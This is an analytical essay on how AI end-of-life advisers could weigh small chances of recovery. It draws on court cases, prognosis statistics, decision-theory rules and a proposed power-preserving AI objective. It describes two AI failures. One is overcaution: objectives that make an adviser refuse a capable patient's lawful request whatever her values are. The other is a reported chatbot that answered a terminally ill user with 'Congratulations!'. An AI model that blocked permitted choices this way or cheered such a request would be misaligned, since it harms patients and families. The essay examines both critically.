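# How AI advisers should weigh a tiny chance of recovery in irreversible end-of-life choices

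## What is being asked of an AI adviser near the end of life?

End-of-life decisions are choices about whether to start, continue or stop treatment that keeps a seriously ill person alive and, where the law allows it, whether to end that person's life with a lethal drug. Patients make these decisions, or relatives and doctors do when the patient cannot. Most depend partly on a prognosis, a forecast of the course of the illness. Prognoses are seldom certain, and there is often some chance, perhaps a very small one, that the patient would get better. AI systems can now contribute to these decisions, and how much weight they give a small chance depends on how their developers built them. A system built to put preventing death ahead of every other aim may oppose a request to stop treatment even when the chance of recovery is one in a thousand, because death is irreversible. A patient or doctor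 might treat the same figure as no chance at all.

Two invented patients illustrate the problem. Margaret is 71 and has pancreatic cancer that has spread to her liver. Her doctors expect her to die within a few months. She is asking for help to die, and she has capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. Joseph is 54. His heart stopped at home, paramedics restarted it, and five days later he is unconscious on a ventilator. He left no written instructions, and his brother, the only relative the hospital has found, does not know what Joseph would want.

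A real case close to Margaret's came up at an Australian parliamentary inquiry, according to The Queenslander's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026). The MP Andrew Hastie described a terminally ill constituent who had told a chatbot about considering assisted dying. The chatbot's replies included "Congratulations!" and "that is wonderful news!" This is a politician's retelling of an email, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general. But it illustrates how an adviser can also fail by enthusiastically encouraging a request, and nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot considered the person's illness.

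### Refusing treatment, withdrawing it and assisted dying

Margaret could decline another round of chemotherapy or take a lethal drug. Joseph's doctors could remove his ventilator. Death may follow in each case, but law and medical ethics treat the three choices differently.

A capable adult's refusal of treatment is the least contested of these choices. The American Medical Association (AMA) holds in its ethics code that such a patient may decline or stop any intervention, even when doctors expect death to follow. A surrogate, who decides for a patient without capacity, may do the same. The AMA also sees no ethical difference between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it, so if Margaret were on a ventilator, she could have it removed as freely as she could have declined it.

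Joseph cannot refuse anything, so someone else has to choose. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state and whose parents wanted her tube feeding stopped. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. A housemate testified that Cruzan had said, about a year before her accident, that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri's highest court found that insufficient, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's requirement. The majority held that choosing for an incapable person differs enough from choosing for oneself to justify stricter procedures. Other legal systems leave more to the doctor. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI in advance care planning, describes a country where doctors making resuscitation decisions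 consider the patient's best interests and have no legal duty to follow the patient's advance plan or an appointed proxy.

Assisted dying means lawfully providing or administering a lethal drug at a patient's request. American courts distinguished it from refusing treatment on two grounds, causation and intent. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that a patient who refuses life support dies of the underlying disease, while one who swallows a prescribed lethal drug dies of the drug. It also reasoned that a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the death, while one who stops treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes. A lower court had rejected the distinction, calling the withdrawal of life support "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide".

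*Vacco* upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide, which then made no exception for doctors who prescribed lethal drugs to terminally ill patients. *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that assisted dying recently became legal in New York and Illinois, though people who want to avoid living with late-stage dementia do not qualify. The medical profession remains divided. The AMA's *Physician-Assisted Suicide* opinion calls the practice incompatible with the doctor's role as healer, but a note to it acknowledges an "irreducible moral tension". The old distinction still matters for AI systems because anyone who forbids one to bring about a death must define what counts as doing so. On the causal reasoning in *Vacco*, if Joseph's ventilator were removed, the cause of his death would be his illness.

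### Four jobs, and the objective behind each

The simplest job for an AI system is giving information. It can explain to Margaret what the law allows where she lives, or tell Joseph's brother what usually happens after doctors remove a ventilator.

Estimating prognosis is a separate job. In the Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025), Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, was hopeful about AI's role in this and said it had already begun to outperform physicians at diagnosis and prognosis. She also warned against letting the forecast determine the decision. A chance of survival below 5% looks different after a sudden violent assault than after years of fighting a chronic illness, when the patient does not want to go through it again.

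Joseph's doctors also need to know what he would choose. The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which a surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. Surrogates are often wrong, and researchers have tried to do better with software. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart stopped. Every version of the model was more accurate than the participants' own partners, but even the best, at 70.6% accuracy, was wrong about roughly three people in ten.

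Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, go further and propose a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records. They accept that nobody could fully verify its predictions, because the patient cannot confirm them while incapable or after death, and a patient who recovers may no longer think as before. The training data may also mislead. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) traces partly to historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those records may treat that mistrust as a preference.

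Finally, a system may act on a request or decline to. With access to the right software, it could send Margaret's application to a doctor or enter the order that ends Joseph's ventilation. A refusal matters more here than in the other jobs. Margaret can look up the law elsewhere if a chatbot declines to explain it, but when an order can only be entered through the system, a refusal may decide the outcome.

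In each job the system has an objective, which is the target against which developers score its outputs during training or the aim they write into its instructions. The choice of target is easy to overlook. A post on the BMJ blogs describes how a plan for an AI assistant for resuscitation decisions ran into trouble over this choice. The team could have trained it to predict the instruction in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, the one patient and doctor would have agreed on together, or the likelihood that staff would actually attempt resuscitation. With no change in his medical condition, Joseph could get opposite answers from a model trained on what hospital staff do and one trained on what patients wanted.

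Objectives set by written instructions also have gaps. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), an experiment on clinical language models, instructed the model to give evidence-based recommendations and to consider the patient's values whenever someone stated them. A model following that instruction would take Margaret's wishes into account, but nobody has stated Joseph's, so it would have no guidance on whether to aim for the longest survival, the least suffering or some mixture. Developers could close the gap with a worst-state rule, which puts avoiding one kind of outcome before every other consideration. If that outcome is death, the recommendation depends entirely on the chance of recovery.

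### What counts as recovery

"Recovery" can mean that the patient survives, regains consciousness, lives independently again, or returns to a life they would accept. The odds can differ severalfold between these meanings.

Even survival rates depend on when survival is measured. *Point-of-care-ultrasound in in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that, of 115 patients whose hearts stopped in hospital, about 35% were alive an hour later, 11% left hospital alive, and 6% were alive at six months.

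The figures fall again if recovery requires consciousness. *Impact of Resuscitation Status and Cardiac Arrest Location on Survival* followed heart patients who had a cardiac arrest before or during a procedure to examine their coronary arteries. Of the 109 whose hearts doctors had restarted before the procedure, about 61% left hospital alive, about 52% left alive and not in a coma, and about 40% had what the study counted as a favourable neurological outcome. Another 22 patients needed a mechanical resuscitation device during the procedure. Three of them left hospital alive, two of those in a coma. The chance of recovery in this small group was therefore 14% or 5%, depending on whether survival in a coma counts as recovery.

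Neither study measured whether the survivors would have accepted the lives they went back to, which is the sense of recovery that matters for Joseph and the hardest to count. Earp and colleagues give the example of a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of regaining his full cognitive and emotional capacities. His rule defines recovery and sets a threshold, which is his break-even probability, the chance at which continuing and stopping treatment are equally good by his own values. Someone who would be content to recognise family and listen to music might set a far lower threshold, and would also have a better chance of the recovery they wanted.

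What a person would accept can also change. Brendel points out that some people with severe spinal cord injuries report, a year later, a better quality of life than before the injury, and that people with cancer who want to die often change their minds once doctors treat their symptoms. But people who have lived for years with a progressive neurological disease often know when they have reached their limit. Margaret may be in either position. Not every wrong forecast in her case would count as a recovery, either. If she lives for eight months instead of three, her doctors misjudged the timing, but she has not got better.

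### Two ways to be wrong

Joseph's doctors may remove his ventilator when he would have recovered, or keep him alive for months in a condition he would have wanted to end. Similarly, Margaret may die with assistance when a treatment would have given her back a life she valued, or spend her last weeks in suffering she had asked to be spared.

In *Cruzan*, the U.S. Supreme Court divided over how to compare the error of wrongly withdrawing treatment with that of wrongly continuing it. The majority reasoned that a wrongful withdrawal cannot be corrected, while a wrongful continuation leaves time for medical advances, new evidence about the patient's wishes, or a change in the law. Missouri could therefore place more of the risk of error on those who wanted to stop treatment. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that either error is irrevocable for the patient because no later decision can undo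 the harm done in the meantime. He added that protecting against one error makes the other more likely. He accepted that the possibility of a medical miracle should count, but as "a part of the patient's calculus", weighed as the patient would weigh it.

The courts in that case accepted that Nancy Cruzan would never recover. The majority worried about ending the life of someone who would have wanted to go on living, which is slightly different from ending the life of someone who would have got better. Its argument still applies here, more strongly to Joseph than to Margaret. Five days after his cardiac arrest, another week of treatment may bring real information about his brain. Margaret has few weeks left, and following an adviser's advice to wait would use them up. The majority was right that only continuing treatment keeps the choice open, but it did not weigh what the patient loses in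 the meantime, and neither does an adviser whose only aim is to prevent death.

### What a small probability means

Suppose a model gives Joseph a 2% chance of recovery. This means that among 100 patients who resemble Joseph in the characteristics the model uses, about two would recover. A model that uses different characteristics puts him in a different group and may give a different number, even if both calculations are correct.

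A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 2% of the patients it gives a 2% chance of recovery do recover. Checking this takes many patients. If a group's true chance of recovery is 1%, there is still a 37% probability that no one in a sample of 100 recovers, so seeing no recoveries is only weak evidence that the true chance is 0.1% rather than 1%.

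False positives are often misunderstood, partly because of the name. In prognostic tests after brain injury, a "positive" result predicts a poor outcome. A false positive is therefore a patient who is predicted to do poorly but recovers, or would have recovered with treatment. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would recover if treatment continued. A test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 2 of those 100, and correctly predicts it for 600 of the other 900. Its false-positive rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. But Joseph's brother, told that the test came back positive, wants to know how many patients with that result would recover, which is 2 in 602, or about one in 300. An adviser that gave him the 2% figure would overstate the chance of recovery about sixfold.

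Doctors sometimes say that no patient in Joseph's condition has ever recovered. How much that proves depends on how many such patients there have been. If the true chance of recovery is *p*, and the patients' outcomes are independent, the probability that none of *n* patients recovers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% probability:

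(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If none of *n* patients recovered, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For example, no recoveries in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of 3%, because the chance of seeing none at that rate is 0.97^100, or about 0.048.

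The 3% is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate. The same record is compatible with a rate of zero, and someone who began by thinking every possible rate equally likely would now put Joseph's chance at about 1%. Researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no recoveries to lower the limit to one in a thousand. One recovery among those 3,000 would raise it to about one in 630.

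The rule also assumes that the patients were alike and were all treated long enough to show whether they would recover. Suppose doctors had withdrawn life support early from 60 of the 100. Those 60 deaths reveal little about what continued treatment would have done, so the upper limit must be calculated from the other 40 patients, and it rises from 3% to 7.5%.

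## What does each decision rule say about a small chance of recovery?

Joseph's doctors can keep him on the ventilator or remove it. A simple model shows how different decision rules treat that choice. Stopping leads to death, which has a value of 0 in the model. Continuing leads to recovery, worth *V*, with probability *p*, and otherwise to a period of suffering and then death, worth −*S*. Both values should be Joseph's own, as far as anyone can work them out. The 0 is a reference point and does not mean that his death would be no loss. By dying now he would lose a possible recovery, which the model includes as *V*.

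The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the higher expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. For continuing, this gives

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*S*

Stopping has an expected value of 0, so the two options are equally good when *pV* = (1 − *p*)*S*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p*\* = *S*/(*V* + *S*)

If the value of recovery (*V*) is 20 and the harm of failed treatment (*S*) is 1, then *p*\* is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and continuing is better at any higher chance of recovery. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *V* to *S*. If Joseph would have dreaded the ventilator twice as much, *S* would be 2 and *p*\* about 9.1%. The grandfather in Earp and colleagues' example, who wanted no treatment below a 25% chance, was in effect treating recovery as three times as good as failed treatment was bad.

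For Margaret, "stopping" means taking the lethal drug and "continuing" means living on with whatever care she accepts. Good pain relief would lower *S*. If she found her remaining weeks worth having, *S* would be negative, and continuing would be better for her even with no chance of recovery.

### Where the formula comes from

Pauker and Kassirer derived the formula for medicine about fifty years ago, to help decide whether to treat someone who may or may not have a disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting *V* for *B* and *S* for *H* gives the formula above. They warn that the probabilities and values must be independent, or the same outcome counts twice. That could easily happen with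 Joseph, because his *p* is the chance of a life he would accept and so already excludes survival with a disability he would reject. A doctor who also lowered *V* because of that disability would be counting it twice.

Few people can put numbers on *V* and *S*. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start from the probability instead. At a given *p*, treatment is worthwhile only if wrongly withholding it would be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as wrongly giving it. Their example is a woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Leaving her untreated would have to be about 16 times as bad as giving her unnecessary antibiotics, and they judged that it was not. For Joseph, the required ratio is 99 at a 1% chance of recovery and 9,999 at one chance in 10,000. His brother may be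 fairly sure that the actual ratio is less than 9,999 even if he has no idea what it is.

Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, ask terminally ill patients about regret instead. The patient rates from 0 to 100 how much they would regret continuing unnecessary treatment (*S*) and how much they would regret entering a hospice when treatment could have kept them alive (*V*). In the worked example, *S* is 50 and *V* is 25, so the patient should continue treatment only if the chance of living beyond six months is above 67%. Living beyond six months is a less demanding outcome than recovery, but the example shows that the break-even probability can be far above 4.8% when a patient dreads unnecessary treatment more than an early death.

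### Verdicts at four probabilities

Other rules use less of this information. Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcome and maximax by their best, regardless of how likely those outcomes are. Minimax regret ranks options by how far each could, at most, fall short of what would have turned out best, with the smallest shortfall first.

The remaining rules single out one worst state. A cap forbids any option whose probability of leading to that state exceeds a set limit, which is 5% in the table. The probability-minimising rule requires whichever option is less likely to lead to it, however small the difference. An act prohibition forbids bringing it about, whatever the odds.

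The table uses *V* = 20 and *S* = 1. Where death is the worst state, death after failed treatment counts the same as death now. The last row assumes that removing the ventilator counts as bringing about a death.

| Rule | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Maximin, death worst | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Maximin, suffering worst | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
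| Maximax | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Minimax regret | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| 5% cap on death | Forbids both | Forbids both | Forbids both | Forbids both |
| Probability-minimising, death worst | Continue | Continue | Continue | Tie |
| Act prohibition on causing death | Refuses to stop | Refuses to stop | Refuses to stop | Refuses to stop |

Expected value is the only rule in the table whose recommendation changes when the chance of recovery drops from 10% to 1%. The value of continuing drops from 1.1 to −0.79.

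Minimax regret recommends continuing ventilation at one chance in 10,000 because it compares only the sizes of the two possible mistakes. The regret is 20 for removing the ventilator from a patient who would have recovered and 1 for continuing with one who would not, whether *p* is 90% or 0.01%. The recommendation changes only when *p* is zero, because recovery is then no longer a possible outcome. For the hospice patient with ratings of 50 and 25, minimax regret favours the hospice at any odds. Tsalatsanis and colleagues instead weight each regret by its probability, which makes their method a form of expected-value reasoning.

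In this rule, regret means the difference between two values, not the feeling. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* surveyed people who had made life-support decisions for adults in intensive care. Six months later, almost three quarters had some regret, and one in five had moderate to strong regret. Regret was greater when the patient had died or was severely impaired, so Joseph's brother might regret either decision. An adviser that tried to spare him that feeling would serve his interests, which may differ from Joseph's.

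### If death is the worst state

Maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes, gives no answer when death is the worst state. Removing Joseph's ventilator ends in death and keeping him on it may end in death too, so the worst outcomes are equal. Leximin, a standard way to break such ties, compares the next-worst outcomes. Stopping offers nothing better than death, while continuing might bring recovery, so leximin favours continuing at any chance above zero. A developer who added this seemingly minor fix would have built an adviser that never favours stopping while recovery is possible.

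The probability-minimising rule leads to the same verdict more directly. Death is certain if the doctors stop and has probability 1 − *p* if they continue, so the rule favours continuing whenever *p* is above zero. Among 10,000 patients who each have a 0.01% chance of recovery, continuing treatment would lead, on average, to one recovery valued at 20 and 9,999 failed treatments valued at −1 each. The rule would still favour continuing if each failure were a thousand times as bad, because the rule does not include *S*.

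If the chance of recovery is exactly zero, the two probabilities are equal and the rule favors neither option, so the choice can depend on the patient's wishes. But an adviser can rarely conclude that the chance is exactly zero, because even a long record with no recoveries cannot establish a rate of zero, and a statistical model will usually produce a very small number. The adviser could round such numbers down to zero, but someone would have to choose the cut-off.

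Everyone dies eventually, so a rule about death also needs a time limit. Without one, the probability of death is 1 under every option, and the probability-minimising rule can't be used to choose between them. With a limit of 30 days, it would require refusing Margaret's request even if she had no chance of recovery, because she is more likely to be alive in 30 days without the lethal drug. Following the rule would then mean prolonging her life for its own sake, whatever her chance of recovery.

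Caps work well when there is a safe option. An investor who rejects any portfolio with more than a 5% chance of ruin can usually hold cash, but Joseph has no safe option. His probability of death is 100% if treatment stops and at least 90% in every column of the table if it continues, so a 5% cap forbids both. Even a 95% cap would permit continuing only in the first column. The developer has to decide what the adviser does when no option passes. If it chooses the option with the lowest probability of death, the cap gives the same advice as the probability-minimising rule for the sickest patients. If it defaults to changing nothing, Joseph stays on the ventilator and Margaret does not get the drug.

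An act prohibition does not depend on *p*, so it rules out Margaret's request whether her chance of recovery is 10% or zero. Someone who believes that intentionally ending a life is always wrong will not see this as a defect, because on that view her prognosis is not the reason for refusing. Whether the prohibition applies to Joseph depends on how the developer defines bringing about a death. Under the causal reasoning in *Vacco*, removing the ventilator would not count, so the rule would not apply. The prohibition is therefore stricter than the probability-minimising rule for Margaret at zero, but it could be more permissive for Joseph at 1%. Proposed AI objectives include both kinds of rule.

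### If suffering is the worst state

Suppose Joseph would think a drawn-out death in intensive care worse than dying now. Maximin then favours stopping, because the worst outcome of continuing is valued at −1 and the worst outcome of stopping at 0. The probability-minimising rule also switches to stopping, because in this model only continuing risks that suffering. An adviser using either rule would go from opposing stopping at a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovery to opposing treatment at a 99% chance, solely because its developers listed a different outcome as worst.

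Negative utilitarians give suffering this priority on principle. They hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and in the strictest version no amount of happiness can make up for unwanted, avoidable suffering. This fits the aims of hospice care, and it could justify helping Margaret to die if nothing else relieved her pain. It is much less appealing for Joseph at 99%. A negative utilitarian can exempt suffering that a patient has agreed to, so that people may choose a harsh treatment in the hope of recovery. But Joseph cannot consent, so the exemption would help him only if someone else's consent could count in place of his.

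Real treatment decisions can also depend on which outcome the patient ranks worst. *Deciding Under Uncertainty* (Lazaridis, 2020) considers severe head injuries in which pressure inside the skull stays dangerously high. Surgeons can remove part of the skull, or doctors can continue with drugs, including barbiturates. In a trial of 408 patients, surgery led to 22 more survivors per 100 patients than drugs did. Of those 22, six were in a vegetative state and 16 depended on others for daily support. Someone who wants above all to survive should have the surgery. Someone who would rather die than live in a dependent state should have the drugs, because the chance of full independence was about the same with either treatment.

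One of Lazaridis's examples is a 57-year-old man who had said he would rather be dead than vegetative. His family thought he would accept needing help outside the home if he could spend time alone in it. Lazaridis therefore recommends surgery over drugs and calls the reasoning maximin. But surgery raised the chance of a vegetative state, the outcome this man ranked below death. Strict maximin would rank the two treatments equally, since either might leave him vegetative, and a rule that minimises the probability of the worst outcome would favour the drugs. The better argument for surgery, which neither rule takes into account, is that it gave him a higher chance of a life he would accept. After a year, about 45% of the surgical patients had at least the level of independence his family described, compared with 32% of the others.

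Relatives face a similar choice soon after many severe brain injuries. *Burying our mistakes* describes it as a choice between accepting almost certain death and risking severe disability or a prolonged death for a chance of a good recovery. Life support is often withdrawn early, which the essay takes as a sign that many decision-makers prefer to accept death. That may be right, but the frequency of withdrawal alone cannot show that they are following a worst-state rule, because relatives who thought recovery almost impossible would make the same choice based on expected value.

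### Decisions about newborns

Doctors who treat extremely premature babies have argued over these questions for decades, with the added difficulty that a newborn has no earlier wishes to consult. According to *Bioethics problems with extremely preterm infants (EPI) at birth*, some countries rely on statistics about survival and disability, while others offer intensive care to every baby born alive. Many Italian neonatologists prefer to judge each baby's condition. In a comparison of 19 countries, doctors in 16 actively resuscitated babies born at 25 weeks, but doctors in only about half did so at 24 weeks.

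Offering intensive care to every baby comes close to treating death as the worst state, a ranking many doctors would reject. *Harm and Uncertainty in Newborn Intensive Care* (Kipnis, 2007) reports on Rhoden's 1986 study of newborn intensive care in Britain, Sweden and the United States. Almost all the physicians Rhoden questioned believed that some impairments are so severe that death could be preferable.

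Kipnis considers survival with intolerable impairments worse than death, and argues that doctors have no duty to override parents who refuse intensive care if it makes that outcome more likely, even if it also makes a good outcome more likely. As newborn care improved, survival among American babies weighing up to 1,000 grams rose from 8% in 1960 to 52% in the early 1980s, while the share of all these babies who survived with a serious handicap rose from 2.3% to 10.4%. Most of those handicaps may have been tolerable, but Kipnis reasons that the intolerable ones probably increased too. On this view, the doctor is like a sailor who can get a line to a drowning crewmate only by firing a harpoon at him. The sailor has no duty to fire, because the shot might kill the crewmate instead of saving him.

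Kipnis appeals to maximin, but the argument depends on the probability-minimising rule. Some babies survived with serious handicaps before intensive care existed, so the worst outcome is possible with or without it, and maximin favours neither option. The probability-minimising rule has the same weakness here as it does with death. Imagine a treatment that gave 50 more babies in every 100 a healthy life and left one more in every 10,000 with intolerable impairments. Kipnis's argument implies that doctors would have no duty to provide it against the parents' wishes. Kipnis replies that nobody has shown what ratio of good to very bad outcomes would be acceptable. An official American report had given a figure of about seven additional normal children for each additional seriously handicapped one. Kipnis's objection is fair against any particular ratio, but it is hard to believe that no ratio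 would be high enough.

The ethicist Dominic Wilkinson takes a more moderate position. According to *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate*, he thinks doctors may withdraw life support from some babies whose lives would probably have been worth living. He argues that keeping a child alive in a life not worth living may be a worse mistake than allowing the death of a child whose life would have been restricted. He therefore gives the first mistake more weight but still counts the second.

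### Are maximax and minimax equally good for a child?

Browne (2022) argues in *Physician Authority, Family Choice, and the Best Interest of the Child* that maximax and minimax are equally in a child's best interest. Minimax minimizes the largest possible loss, and it leads to the same choice as maximin when suffering is the worst outcome. If Browne is right, parents who want everything done and parents who want treatment to stop may both be acting in their child's interest, and doctors have no grounds to overrule either.

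The argument is strongest when nobody knows the odds. In *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson treats maximin, maximax and minimax regret as rules for decisions made in ignorance, not for decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known. If parents had no idea whether their baby had a 1% or a 90% chance of recovery, it would be hard to call either hope or caution a mistake.

Parents of premature babies usually know something about the odds. Wilkinson (2016), in *Who should decide for critically ill neonates and how?*, compares two babies about to be born at a little over 24 weeks of pregnancy. With resuscitation, Mary's well-grown daughter has a 78% chance of survival and, if she survives, a two-in-three chance of mild or no long-term impairment. Louise's smaller son has a 31% chance of survival and, if he survives, a 30% chance of the same result. The overall chance of surviving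 with mild or no impairment is therefore about 52% for the girl and 9% for the boy. Maximax would treat both babies and minimax would treat neither. If the break-even probability is 25%, expected value favours treating only the girl. Minimax would favour stopping even with a 99% chance of recovery, when continuing has an expected value of about 19.8 (with *V* = 20 and *S* = 1).

Browne could reply that the odds do not settle the matter, because people disagree about *V* and *S* and a newborn cannot say which values are right. This is a good reason to give parents some discretion, but it doesn't make every choice equally good. Suppose reasonable people value recovery at between 3 and 100 times the harm of failed treatment. Their break-even probabilities then range from 25% down to about 1%, so they would all treat Mary's daughter but disagree about Louise's son. Wilkinson also favours basing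 parental discretion on prognosis, but acknowledges that the numbers are hard to set. The chair of an American Academy of Pediatrics group that wrote guidance on these decisions reported that its members could not agree.

Browne's practical guideline is more restrained than the claim about maximax and minimax. Under the guideline, parents may refuse life-sustaining treatment if it causes suffering that is "more than can be borne", even when doctors expect the child to recover fully. Expected value can support this without minimax. A child who recovers has still suffered through the treatment, so *V* should be the value of the recovered life minus that suffering. If the suffering is bad enough, *V* is negative, and stopping is better even when recovery is certain.

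The other half of the guideline is harder to defend. Browne would let parents demand treatment as long as saving the child is physically possible and the child would probably be glad to be alive. A treatment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the child meets the first condition, but it is in the child's interest only if recovery would benefit the child about 10,000 times as much as failed treatment would harm them.

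## Which proposed AI objectives would refuse an irreversible request?

Several researchers have proposed objectives that make an AI system cautious about changes nobody can undo. One objective, which aims to preserve people's power to choose, would refuse Margaret's request and favour keeping Joseph on his ventilator at any chance of recovery above zero. The other objectives' recommendations depend on details their designers had no reason to settle, such as what counts as harm or what would have happened anyway. Researchers have tested these objectives mostly in small simulated worlds or on old hospital records, and there are no reports of anyone using them to advise on end-of-life decisions.

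### An objective that counts what people can still do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed AI systems that try to increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They revised the proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their system needs a model of how people behave and how the world responds, and a list of goals that somebody might have, but it does not try to work out what a person actually wants.

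The calculation starts with single goals. For each one, the system estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Call this *C*. The system then adds up the squares of these numbers to measure the person's power:

*X* = Σ *C*²

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an *X* of 2, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, has an *X* of 4 × 0.5² = 1. Both papers report power in bits, so each doubling of *X* adds one bit.

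To combine people, the system gives each of them a penalty of *X*^(−ξ), where ξ is positive, and tries to keep the total low now and in the future. If ξ is 1, the penalty is 1/*X*. This protects people who have few options. Cutting someone from two options to one raises their penalty from 0.5 to 1. No benefit to one other person who already has two options can make up for that, because that person's penalty starts at 0.5 and always stays above zero.

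The penalty grows without limit as *X* approaches zero. It is 100 when *X* is 0.01 and 10,000 when *X* is 0.0001. If a dead person could attain no goals at all, *X* would be zero and the penalty infinite. Both of Joseph's options carry some chance of death, so both would have an infinite expected penalty and the system could not choose between them. Maximin produces the same tie.

Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by making the set of goals wide enough. In the 2025 version, every possible course of events must fulfil at least one goal, which keeps *X* above zero. In the 2026 version, every possible state of the world must fulfil at least one goal, including states in which Joseph is dead. *X* therefore cannot fall below 1, and the penalty for one person cannot rise above 1.

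The calculation also has to keep counting people after they die. If a developer removed them from the sum at death, Joseph's penalty would disappear and his death would look like an improvement, because in the 2026 formula leaving a person out has the same effect as giving that person unlimited power.

### Joseph's ventilator, with numbers

Neither paper discusses requests to die or to stop treatment, so applying the formula to Joseph requires some assumptions. Suppose he could reliably attain any of 100 goals after recovering, so *X* is 100. While he is unconscious or dead, only the goal that his current state fulfils counts as attained, so *X* is 1. With ξ = 1, his penalty is 0.01 in each period after recovery and 1 in every other period. Each period counts 1% less than the one before, a discount that Heitzig and Potham use in several examples.

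If the doctors stop treatment, the total penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 100. If they continue, Joseph spends one more period unconscious. He then either recovers for good, with probability *p*, or dies. The expected total is

1 + 99(1 − *p*) + 0.99*p* = 100 − 98.01*p*

This penalty is below 100 whenever *p* is above zero, so a system that always chose the lower penalty would always continue. But Heitzig and Potham worry that their measure misses some aspects of power, so they have the system choose partly at random, with better options more likely to be chosen. The last column of the table uses the degree of randomness from their 2025 experiment.

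| Chance of recovery | Expected penalty if treatment continues | Probability that the system continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.2 | 63% |
| 1% | 99.0 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 99.99 | 50.01% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |

At a 1% chance of recovery, this system would remove the ventilator about 49 times in 100. If a developer reduced the randomness in its choices, it would continue treatment more often. No setting would make it more likely to stop treatment than continue it, because in this example continuing never leaves Joseph with less power than stopping does.

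The formula has no separate term for suffering. "Being free of pain" could be one of the 100 goals, but every goal has the same weight, so unbearable pain that left Joseph's other abilities intact would lower *X* from 100 to 99.

Margaret's chance of recovery hardly affects this system's decision. Suppose she has 90 days left and can attain five goals each day, so that her penalty is 0.2 a day while she lives and 1 a day afterwards. With the same 1% discount per day, the total penalty is about 52 if she lives out the 90 days and about 100 if she takes the drug now. Even with the randomness, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the system refuses her. Refusing would protect her remaining options, whether or not she still wanted to use them.

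As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system could start out ignorant of people's goals, gradually learn which ones they have, and give those more weight. If Margaret's wish to die carried most of the weight, supplying the drug would increase her measured power. This weighting would make the system more like an ordinary assistant, and it would need to be right about what she wanted.

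### Asking for confirmation, then obeying

Two of Heitzig and Potham's results bear on Margaret's request, and they conflict. In the first, a person orders the system to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The system can ask for confirmation before acting, which catches mistakes but causes delay, and a correct order may fail if the person confirms it wrongly. With a 1% discount per step, the 2025 paper finds that the system should ask twice. The 2026 paper also discounts the time taken by the successful round, and finds that the system should ask only once. Asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.891 to 0.964, and asking again lowers it to 0.958. After asking, the system obeys, because otherwise the person would never have had the choice.

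The second result is about a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives a person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. In Heitzig and Potham's example, where the person starts with an *X* of 100, the system supplies the pill only if the chance that the person will take it in any one period is below about one in a million. Margaret intends to take the drug she is asking for, so a system applying this threshold would refuse her.

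The results differ because the calculation about confirmation gives no weight to the person's future power, while the coma example gives each future period 99% of the weight of the one before. With no weight on the future, the coma formula would also have the system hand over the pill every time. So the system obeys Margaret only when its developers have set it to ignore everything she would lose by dying. The 2026 paper keeps the claim about self-harm but presents it as a hypothesis without formal analysis.

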